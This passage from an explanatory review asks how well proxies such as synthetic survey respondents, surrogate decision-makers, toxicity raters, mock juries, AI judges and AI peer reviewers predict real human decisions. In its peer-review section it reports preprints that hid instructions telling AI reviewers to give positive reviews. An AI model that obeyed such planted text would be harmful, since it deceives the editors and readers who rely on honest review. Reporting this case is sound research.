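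The additional information also made the simulated sample more realistic. It roughly halved most of the distortions that the researchers measured, without eliminating them.

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average error in the mean answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

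The gap between the education groups with the highest and lowest accuracy also fell, from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. Both reduced gaps are slightly smaller than the gaps in how consistently the participants themselves answered. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 for always predicting the average choice. As in the study by Peng and colleagues, the simulated people were too rational.

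The two studies probably reached different conclusions partly because they used different questions. The General Social Survey covers religion, family, work and politics, which people also talk about when telling their life stories. Even after the researchers removed overlapping questions, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A life story or a personality test reveals less about whether someone will share a particular news article. Park and colleagues also used a newer model than Peng and colleagues, which may account for some of the difference.

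Interviews make this method more expensive than writing a demographic profile. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview, the first round of surveys and the experiments. A shorter interview might be enough, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The developer must also recruit a sample that represents the public, but saves money later because the same twins can answer many new questions.

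Supporters of the method also have commercial interests. Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a startup based on Park's work, recently raised $100 million.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers also use synthetic respondents to predict how much a message or policy will change people's answers. This could be easier than predicting the answers themselves, because a model whose answers are all too liberal by the same amount can still get the change right. Peng and colleagues cite Hewitt and colleagues (2024) as evidence that language models can reproduce the direction of experimental effects.

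The five experiments in the study by Park and colleagues support this. Simulations based on interviews and surveys predicted which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five, but they overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Simulations based on demographics overestimated them by a factor of 8.2, and showed a significant effect in one experiment where people did not.

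A researcher who plans a study around an effect estimate 4.9 times too large will recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

Five experiments are few, and all came from published research the model may have seen in training. Peng and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. A synthetic sample that reproduces famous results may therefore fail on a researcher's new question.

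Simulations may still be useful for deciding which of several ideas to test on people. Researchers at Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, compared 996 Americans with simulated respondents. They concluded that simulations suit exploratory research but can't replace measurement, as Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports.

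### Samples that reproduce themselves

A pollster who has no human answers for comparison might check a synthetic survey by running it again. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the German research center blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarizes a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues that tested how useful this check is. They gave the same survey about plant-based alternatives to meat to a new sample of people in each of three successive weeks, and created 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

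The simplest method had a model write a whole batch of respondents from a single prompt. These samples passed 59% of the researchers' checks for consistency between waves. Creating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. The best method first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. Its samples passed 86% of the checks, compared with 87% for the human samples.

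But even the consistent samples often differed greatly from the human ones. Their average agreement with people was below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Random variation among people can't explain much of this, because the three human samples were very similar to each other. Repeating a synthetic survey mainly shows that the model represents the public consistently, though it may do so inaccurately.

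Results may also change when the model does. Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same prompt over three months. Newer models are not necessarily more accurate, either. In Verasight's early test, GPT-4o mini was the most accurate of five OpenAI models, and Verasight found that o3 and GPT-5, which came out later, did worse.

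## Can outsiders judge on behalf of the people affected?

Surrogates, usually relatives, correctly predict a patient's treatment wishes about two thirds of the time, and in one comparison they did no better than a simple rule based on what most people want. Outsiders who rate harmful language usually give ratings similar to those from members of the targeted groups. But outsiders and members disagree sharply about some comments, and majority voting hides those disagreements.

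### Relatives and treatment decisions

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient chose or the next of kin. The surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. Surrogates often know the patient far better than a crowd rater or a digital twin could.

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so they test surrogates with imagined cases. In one case, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and will probably never wake up. People who can still decide for themselves say whether they would want doctors to restart their heart then, and their surrogates separately predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate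 pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), a follow-up to the review by the same team, tested how much surrogates' personal knowledge of the patient improves their predictions. It compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the individual. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts that the patient would refuse it. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Many scenarios gave no probabilities, so the researchers had to decide whether a description such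 as "unlikely" counted as good or bad news, which may have helped the rule. Even so, the surrogates' knowledge of the patient seems to have added little.

A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how a high agreement rate can be misleading. Patients and their surrogates agreed in 96% of 200 pairs on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been more accurate, and surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Patients were more evenly split on whether to join one kind of clinical trial, and surrogates predicted those answers no better than chance (kappa −0.02).

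Surrogates' own wishes are one source of error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) similarly reports that in dementia cases, surrogates' assumptions about quality of life seem to affect what they recommend.

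Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they decided according to the patient's best interests rather than trying to predict the patient's choice. Real decisions may therefore match patients' wishes less often than surrogates' test answers do. Even a perfect prediction could be out of date by the time doctors need it, because about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

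### Talking about it beforehand

The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when patients had already told them what they wanted. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know".

Other studies are more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews research in which the median agreement between patients and surrogates was 71%. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. But the discussions may not have caused the difference, since families that discuss death may also be closer.

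Randomized trials avoid that problem. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement improved or stayed the same on all 12 questions after the discussion, but the change was not statistically significant. In the control group, agreement improved on three questions and fell on six. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* was a larger trial, with 426 pairs. Pairs who did the planning with health workers at dialysis centers agreed more about the goals of end-of-life care than pairs who received usual care.

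A guided conversation may therefore help more than having discussed the subject before. But a relative who agrees with the patient on general goals may still fail to predict a specific choice. Patients may also adopt their relative's view during the conversation, which raises agreement without making the relative a better predictor.

### Patient preference predictors

If a rule that ignores the individual can be as accurate as surrogates, a statistical model that uses some personal information might be more accurate. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a model, called a patient preference predictor, in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their treatment wishes, learn how those wishes vary with characteristics such as age and religion, and use the results to estimate what a particular patient would choose.

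*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) describes the first machine-learning version. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographics, one on information that health records are likely to contain, and one on richer data about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. As in the stroke study, that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many participants wanted the treatment.

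A more ambitious proposal is the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model trained further on a patient's emails, health records, interviews or other data. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with the kind of case P4 is meant for, in which a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue artificial feeding.

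*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a family with an email in which the patient refused life support hardly needs a model to interpret it, while her restaurant reviews alone would give a model little evidence of what she would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They imagine a P4 citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. A relative might not know about such an email, and some patients have no relatives to ask. Earp and colleagues want doctors and families to weigh the prediction along with other evidence.

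The proposal's supporters also cite the interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues. However, the interviews improved predictions of attitudes but not of choices in economic games, so the simulations' success may not carry over to medical decisions.

There is still little direct evidence. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users, but doesn't give the number of participants or a comparison with relatives. This prototype also suggests choices to people who can still decide for themselves. If users saw the suggestion before they answered, some of the agreement could have arisen because it persuaded them.

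Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested whether GPT-4 could learn preferences from a person's earlier choices. Each question offered two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the other 20, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, so the study doesn't directly show how well GPT-4 predicts real people.

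Examples helped language models much less in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tested decisions about kidney allocation. Seeing 20 of a person's decisions barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions, if at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the examples contained information about the person's preferences that the language models failed to use.

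Any predictor is also hard to check on the patients who need it, because they can't say whether its prediction is right. Earp and colleagues suggest testing with imagined cases, as in the studies of surrogates, and following people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that 18 years after the original proposal, no hospital or clinic had adopted a predictor.

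### Raters from the targeted groups

Websites find abusive comments with automatic filters, which developers usually train on labels from crowd raters. Many of those raters don't belong to the groups that the comments attack. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether members of those groups label comments differently from outsiders. They recruited three groups of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control group who were neither. Five raters from each group labeled each of 25,500 news comments, for a total of 382,500 sets of ratings. Two thirds of the comments were selected because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

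The table shows the control group's odds of applying each label relative to the other two groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means the control group applied the label less often.

| Label | Compared with LGBTQ raters | Compared with African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.96 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Insult | 0.93 | 1.07 |
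| Profanity | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Threat | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Most of these differences are small. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 would mean that the control group called about 9.6% toxic. Nearly all the differences are statistically significant because the sample is large. But the same raters labeled many comments, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than calculated. The largest gap is for threats, which were rare.

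The averages are similar partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the control group's average toxicity rating differed from that of African American raters by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was almost the same for LGBTQ raters. One sarcastic comment said the press would call a white gunman "mentally ill" instead of a terrorist. All five control raters marked it as toxic, but no African American rater did. The reverse happened with a comment that pointedly stated the race of a killer and his victims. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, while no LGBTQ rater did.

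Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and a few extreme splits would occur by chance among 25,500 comments. Chance also contributes to the 12%. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two random groups of five would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Comparing raters from the same group with each other would have shown how much of the disagreement was related to identity. Still, the examples suggest that outsiders may mistake a complaint about prejudice for prejudice itself and miss an insinuation that the targeted group recognizes.

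The researchers also trained a separate filter on each group's labels. On HateCheck, a standard test of hate-speech filters, the LGBTQ raters' filter had the highest AUC, 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control group's and 0.71 for the African American raters'. The order was reversed on a test set of ordinary news comments, where the African American raters' filter scored 0.91, the control group's 0.90 and the LGBTQ raters' 0.87. But neither test set used labels from specially recruited group members, so a low score may only mean that a filter disagrees with the usual raters.

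### Predicting another person's offense or emotion

A developer who can't recruit members of a group might ask outsiders to predict the group's reaction instead of giving their own. Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) call this "vicarious offense" in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They asked Republicans, Democrats and independents whether political comments offended them and whether the comments would offend people with other political views. The researchers could then compare, for example, Democrats' predictions about Republicans with Republicans' own answers. Neither people nor language models reliably predicted the other groups' reactions.

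Similar problems arise when outsiders label emotions. The crowd workers in Snow and colleagues' study rated the emotional content of news headlines, which any reader can judge. What the writer of a personal message felt is harder to tell. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels with the emotions that writers reported for their own texts, and found that both human annotators and language models often misjudged what the writers felt. The models were generally more accurate than the human annotators. The human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, but telling the models the writer's demographics helped only slightly.

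### Majority votes and juries

Developers usually combine several raters' labels by majority vote. Suppose 100 people judge a remark about a minority, and ten of them belong to that minority. Nine of the ten find the remark offensive, as do 18 of the other 90. That makes 27 votes out of 100, so the remark is labeled "not offensive" in the training data, and a filter that lets it through counts as correct. Adding more raters doesn't change the result if the proportions stay the same.

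Recording the share of votes instead of the majority verdict solves only part of the problem. A different remark might offend three of the ten minority members and 24 of the others. It would also get 27%, although most of the minority does not object to it.

A small panel may include no one from the minority. African Americans made up 13.4% of the US population when Goyal and colleagues ran their study. If developers picked panels of five raters at random from that population, nearly half of the panels would include no African Americans, and only about 2% would have an African American majority.

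In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose whose votes count. They train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The user chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six members of the minority and six other people. The program selects annotators who match, predicts each one's verdict and combines the results. With the proportions in the example above, such a jury would cast an average of 6.6 of its 12 votes for "offensive" on the first remark, a narrow majority. When practitioners designed their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

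The method makes the choice of judges explicit, but someone still has to decide who belongs on the jury and in what proportion. The jurors' verdicts are also predictions, which may be less accurate for groups with few annotators in the data. Synthetic surveys have similar trouble with small groups, and simulated customers failed to reveal a gap between speakers of different dialects.

### Disagreement within groups

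Critics of group-based juries can reply that people who share an identity often disagree, so a few members can't speak for everyone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that members of marginalized groups may be biased against their own communities. They also assigned each rater to only one group, so a Black lesbian rater's judgments counted as either African American or LGBTQ, but not both. Groups also aren't always stricter about abuse that may affect them. In earlier research by Wulczyn and colleagues, women on average rated Wikipedia comments as less toxic than men did.

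This is a reason to recruit more raters from each group, since a few can easily suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. If a group is evenly divided, five randomly chosen members will vote 5–0 or 4–1 about 38% of the time. With 20 members, a split of 16–4 or wider will occur only about 1% of the time.

The DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released in 2023, has enough raters for such comparisons. In one part, more than 100 people in the United States judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. The dataset records each rating with the rater's gender, age and ethnicity, so a developer can check whether a group agrees about a conversation before treating the majority verdict as the group's opinion.

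## Do mock reviewers predict regulators, courts and peer reviewers?

Mock reviewers, such as mock jurors and practice review panels, are people or models that rehearse an official decision. Student mock jurors usually reach verdicts similar to those of other adult mock jurors, but few studies have compared mock juries with real ones. In a simulated appeal, a language model followed precedent more strictly than federal judges did. AI reviewers of research papers can predict a human reviewer's score about as well as another human can, but neither is very accurate because peer reviewers often disagree. Published tests of simulated regulators seem to be rare.

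### Students as mock jurors

Lawyers use mock juries to rehearse their arguments, and researchers use them because courts almost never let anyone observe real deliberations. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) counted 113 jury simulations published in the first 20 years of *Law and Human Behavior*. About 65% used students as jurors, and 55% presented the trial in writing. Students rarely serve on real juries, so critics have long worried that they judge cases differently from actual jurors.

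Bornstein found 26 studies that compared students with other adults, and verdicts differed in only five. Students were more likely to acquit in two murder cases and a robbery case, and they awarded more compensation to victims of illegal searches. But in the fifth study, they accepted a claim of self-defense less often in one of three cases. Researchers often vary a detail of the trial, such as whether an expert testifies, to see how it affects the verdict. In 24 of the 26 studies, these details affected students and other adults in the same way.

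A study may find no significant difference because it was too small. If 50% of students and 60% of other adults would convict, a study with 100 people in each group would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Pooling many studies reduces this problem. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 53 studies with 17,716 participants, Bornstein and colleagues found no overall difference in guilty verdicts between students and other adults.

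Individual studies can still differ from the average. McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman (2010), in *Reality check*, simulated a hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent offender in a psychiatric institution and compared 138 students with 240 people chosen to represent the jury-eligible public. The representative group was more punitive and found the clinical expert more persuasive. If the offender's lawyer had rehearsed this case with students, the lawyer would have underestimated the risk of losing.

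How researchers present the trial also seems to matter less than one might expect. Only three of the 11 studies in Bornstein's review found that it affected verdicts, and the direction of the effect varied. People who listened to a recording of one murder trial convicted less often than people who read about it, while people who watched a video of another murder trial convicted more often.

But all these studies compared students with other mock jurors, who also knew that no defendant would go to prison. The results therefore mainly show that students are a good substitute for more expensive mock jurors. They don't show that either group predicts real juries.

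### Real consequences

The effect of real consequences is hard to test, because no court would let researchers tell a real jury that its verdict doesn't count. *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) found only five direct tests. One used real trials. In the other four, students judged a fellow student accused of misconduct, and the researchers told some of them that the case was real.

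| Case | Effect of real or apparently real consequences |
|---|---|
| Ten criminal trials in a US federal court | Fewer convictions |
| Stealing an exam | More convictions |
| Damaging university property | No significant difference |
| Plagiarism | No difference in the average penalty, but mitigating testimony reduced it only when the case seemed real |
| Cheating on an exam | More convictions, but only when the evidence was weak and the students would choose the punishment |

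Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel's study of real trials is the most relevant to courts. Two additional juries sat through each trial, received the usual juror's fee and deliberated in separate rooms. They tended to convict more often than the real jury, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence when a defendant's freedom is at stake.

However, lawyers for both sides had removed people they didn't want from the real jury. One of the additional juries consisted of the people they had removed, and the other was a random sample from the jury pool. Some of the difference in verdicts may therefore come from jury selection, and ten trials are too few to separate the two explanations.

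A different problem with the student experiments is that participants may not have believed the cover story. In the plagiarism study, only 30% of those told the case was real had no doubts about it, and 64% doubted that their opinion would affect the outcome. The property damage study had a more convincing cover story. One actor played a university official, and another pretended to be a juror who had to leave because she had read about the case. Only seven of the 108 participants who were supposed to think the case was real showed suspicion or confusion. This study found no effect on verdicts.

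Real consequences may also change what influences jurors. In the first stolen-exam experiment in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, Wilson and Donnerstein found that the defendant's character affected judgments of guilt only when participants thought the case was hypothetical. Participants who thought it was real also remembered more of the evidence. If the finding about character holds in court, mock juries exaggerate how much a defendant's likability matters.

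### Deliberation

Most mock jurors never discuss the case with anyone. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries that did deliberate and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins. Individual opinions are therefore highly informative about the verdict, but the share of individuals who would convict is not the share of juries that would. If 70% of people would convict, a randomly chosen jury of 12 will start with a majority for conviction 88% of the time.

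Deliberation may also weaken some of jurors' prejudices. *Mock juries, real trials* (Ross, 2024) describes a dispute in the United Kingdom about whether jurors believe "rape myths", which are false beliefs about, for example, how a genuine victim would behave. A review of mock jury research found overwhelming evidence that they do, but a project that surveyed real jurors after their trials found that hardly any did.

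Neither kind of evidence is very good. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* points out that the review cited 28 quantitative studies of whether people who believe these myths are more reluctant to convict. Of these, 25 found a link, but only two included deliberation. The surveys of real jurors rely on what jurors are willing to admit. The same project reports that 87% of jurors would have preferred not to be called, so people who volunteer for a mock jury may be unusual.

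The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* was a more realistic experiment in which participants watched an hour-long video of a trial and deliberated. It was the first mock jury study to reproduce Scotland's system of 15 jurors, three possible verdicts and a simple majority. Some participants expressed rape myths, but other jurors very often challenged those myths. A survey of individual mock jurors would have recorded these beliefs without showing that other jurors challenged them.

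Ross's solution is to let mock juries watch and discuss real trials. Oxford researchers did this for 30 trials in the early 1970s, Diamond and Zeisel's study eventually covered 12 trials, and a more recent study in Korea used the same method. These mock jurors still know that their verdict won't count, but they hear the real witnesses and the full evidence.

Even a very realistic mock jury can't reliably predict a single verdict, because two real juries might disagree about the same case. An article on the legal news site JD Supra advises lawyers not to rely on mock juries for a specific result and recommends using at least three panels. Three is still a small sample, since if real juries would split evenly on a case, all three panels would reach the same verdict a quarter of the time.

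Judges who watch the same trial are another possible proxy for juries. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries heard. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. The judges would have convicted 83% of the defendants, while the juries convicted 67%. Corrected for the agreement expected by chance, this gives a kappa of about 0.43. When they disagreed, the jury was nearly always more lenient, which the agreement rate alone does not show.

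### Language models as judges

Some American judges have begun to consult language models. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. If models decided cases the way courts do, lawyers could use them to predict decisions.

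In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. The experiment varied whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Students may therefore substitute well for community members on a mock jury but poorly for experienced judges.

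Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), describes prompts that asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner suggests that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which present decisions as the result of legal rules and leave out the judge's other motives.

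The evidence about the human judges is limited because there were only 31 of them, or about eight for each of the four versions of the case. They were also deciding a hypothetical appeal. If a defendant's character matters more when nothing is at stake, as it did in Wilson and Donnerstein's first experiment, these judges might be less sympathetic in a real case, and GPT-4o might predict their real decisions better than it predicted their hypothetical ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the results may not hold for current ones.

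In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a second experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. A litigant might well prefer the models' decisions, but a lawyer trying to predict a particular judge's ruling needs a proxy that also predicts that judge's mistakes.

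Courts also have to decide what words mean to ordinary people, and for that task a surrogate has to predict the public's judgments. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) discusses an experiment by Choi in which people and models answered questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, about as much as a typical individual did (21 to 23 points).

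That is a low standard for a court that wants to know what the public thinks. If individuals typically differ from the average by 22 points, the mean answer of 25 random people will differ from it by only 4 or 5 points, so a small survey would be much more accurate than any of these models.

Researchers disagree about how well models do on such questions in general. *Generative Gap Filling* cites several studies in which models accurately reproduced ordinary people's legal judgments. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations were unstable and differed from people's. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

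*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between how comprehensive a model's reasoning was and whether it correctly predicted the decision of the European Court of Human Rights. Three human annotators scored the reasoning in 60 model responses. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.33, but these results give lawyers no reason to trust a prediction because the argument for it is thorough. LLM judges didn't help identify reliable predictions either, since they agreed with each other more than with the human annotators.

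### Judging facts and judging violations

Many official decisions apply a rule to facts. A developer might therefore ask crowd raters only about the facts and let a program apply the rule. *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can make the system harsher than people would be.

The researchers wrote rules for four kinds of material: clothing, meals, dogs and online comments. One rule banned aggressive dogs from an apartment building. One group of participants answered questions about the features of each photo or text, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without seeing the rule. Another group read the rule and decided whether each item broke it. The researchers could then compare the violations implied by the first group's answers with those the second group found.

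When people judged only the features, their answers implied more violations for all four kinds of material, with average differences ranging from about 8 percentage points for clothing to 20 points for dogs. People seem more reluctant to find a violation when they know their answer amounts to an accusation. For example, someone might describe a dog with bared teeth as aggressive but hesitate to say that its owner has broken the building's rules.

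The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted people's judgments of violations. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people saw none. They did especially badly on items that people disagreed about. Adding more factual labels would not fix this, because the people who gave those labels were answering a different question.

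An LLM judge working through a checklist could likewise identify every feature correctly and still find more violations than a regulator or a court would. Experts' criteria can make LLM judges much more accurate, as in *PRBench*, but a developer also needs the official's overall verdict on some cases to check whether the checklist is too strict.

### Peer review

Scientific conferences and funding agencies ask researchers to judge each other's work. The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have measured how consistent these judgments are. In 2014, they sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, with this result:

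| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 74% of the papers, but rejecting every paper would have matched either committee's decisions about as often. Their kappa was about 0.33. Each committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when there were many more submissions, using 10% of them. The committees agreed on 77% of the papers, and different reviewers would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

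Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Rejected papers with higher review scores tended to have more citations, but accepted papers' scores had no relationship with their citations. They concluded that the committees were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

Grant reviewers can be even less consistent. Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers in four panels and 25 real applications. Reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than their scores for different applications. The agency had eventually funded all 25 (16 at the first attempt), so the applications were probably close in quality. Reviewers might well have agreed about weak applications, but funding agencies have to make many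 of their hardest decisions among good ones.

These results mean that no proxy can predict a single committee's decisions very accurately. *The AI Scientist* (Lu and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic reviewer based on GPT-4o, which predicted acceptance with 65% balanced accuracy on 500 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The researchers calculated 66% for human reviewers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The two figures come from different conferences and different kinds of comparison, so they show only that the AI reviewer was in roughly the same range as human reviewers.

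A newer tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (2025), allows a more direct comparison with human reviewers. When its developers tested it on about 150 submissions to ICLR 2025, its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. It predicted acceptance less well than human scores did, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.84, but this comparison favors the human reviewers because the conference used their scores to make its decisions.

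An author who wants feedback before submitting a paper may learn as much from such a tool as from one colleague. A conference that replaced its reviewers with the tool would take a bigger risk, because a single AI reviewer's biases would affect the review of every paper.

AI reviewers may also be too lenient. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reviewers used AI help on at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was more often higher. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had an AI-assisted review. The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from which reviewers chose to use AI.

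Authors can also write for the AI reviewer. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing instructions for AI tools to give a positive review, hidden in white or tiny text. A human reviewer would not normally see these instructions or follow them.

### Regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug before deciding. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, so comparing its decisions with the votes shows how well one group of experts predicts the regulator. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee.

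Daval and colleagues (2023) found closer agreement, 88%, for votes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. The two studies differ on which side is stricter, perhaps because Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until late 2022, which gave companies that were first turned down time to submit more evidence and win approval. A positive vote is therefore a good predictor of eventual approval, but a weaker predictor of approval at the first attempt.

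Advisory committees also have advantages that a company's mock panel lacks. The FDA chooses the questions and gives the committee its own staff's analysis. The FDA also knows the result of the vote before it decides, so some of the agreement may reflect the committee's influence rather than its ability to predict. A private panel that had no contact with the FDA would probably predict its decisions less well. But the FDA tends to call committees for difficult applications, and a mock panel might do better on easy ones.

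Language models could also simulate regulators, but few studies seem to have directly compared a simulated regulator's decisions with a real one's. One obstacle is that drug applications are mostly confidential. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters explaining why it had initially refused to approve a drug. A developer could use such letters to check whether a model raises the same objections as the FDA. But the first batch covered drugs that the FDA later approved, and a model that objected to everything would score well on a test that contained only refusals.

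The FDA also sets standards for the stand-ins that companies use in their own tests. Its 2016 guidance on medical devices asks companies to test whether participants who represent the intended users can use a device safely. If nurses and patients will both use an infusion pump, the company should test at least 15 of each. It should not normally use its own employees, who may know too much about the device to make the mistakes a patient would.

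A test with 15 representative users will still miss some problems. A mistake that one user in ten would make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in the test, and the chance falls to 54% for a mistake that one in 20 would make.

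## Do AI oversight experiments with stand-in judges carry over to real overseers?

The evidence so far suggests that results from stand-in judges carry over only in part. Lay judges usually choose the right answer more often after two AI systems debate a question than after one system argues for an answer. Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern in early experiments, but in a 2026 study most of them gained little or nothing from debates that helped people. The human judges were also not the experts or officials who would oversee real systems, and every question had a known answer.

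### Sandwiching

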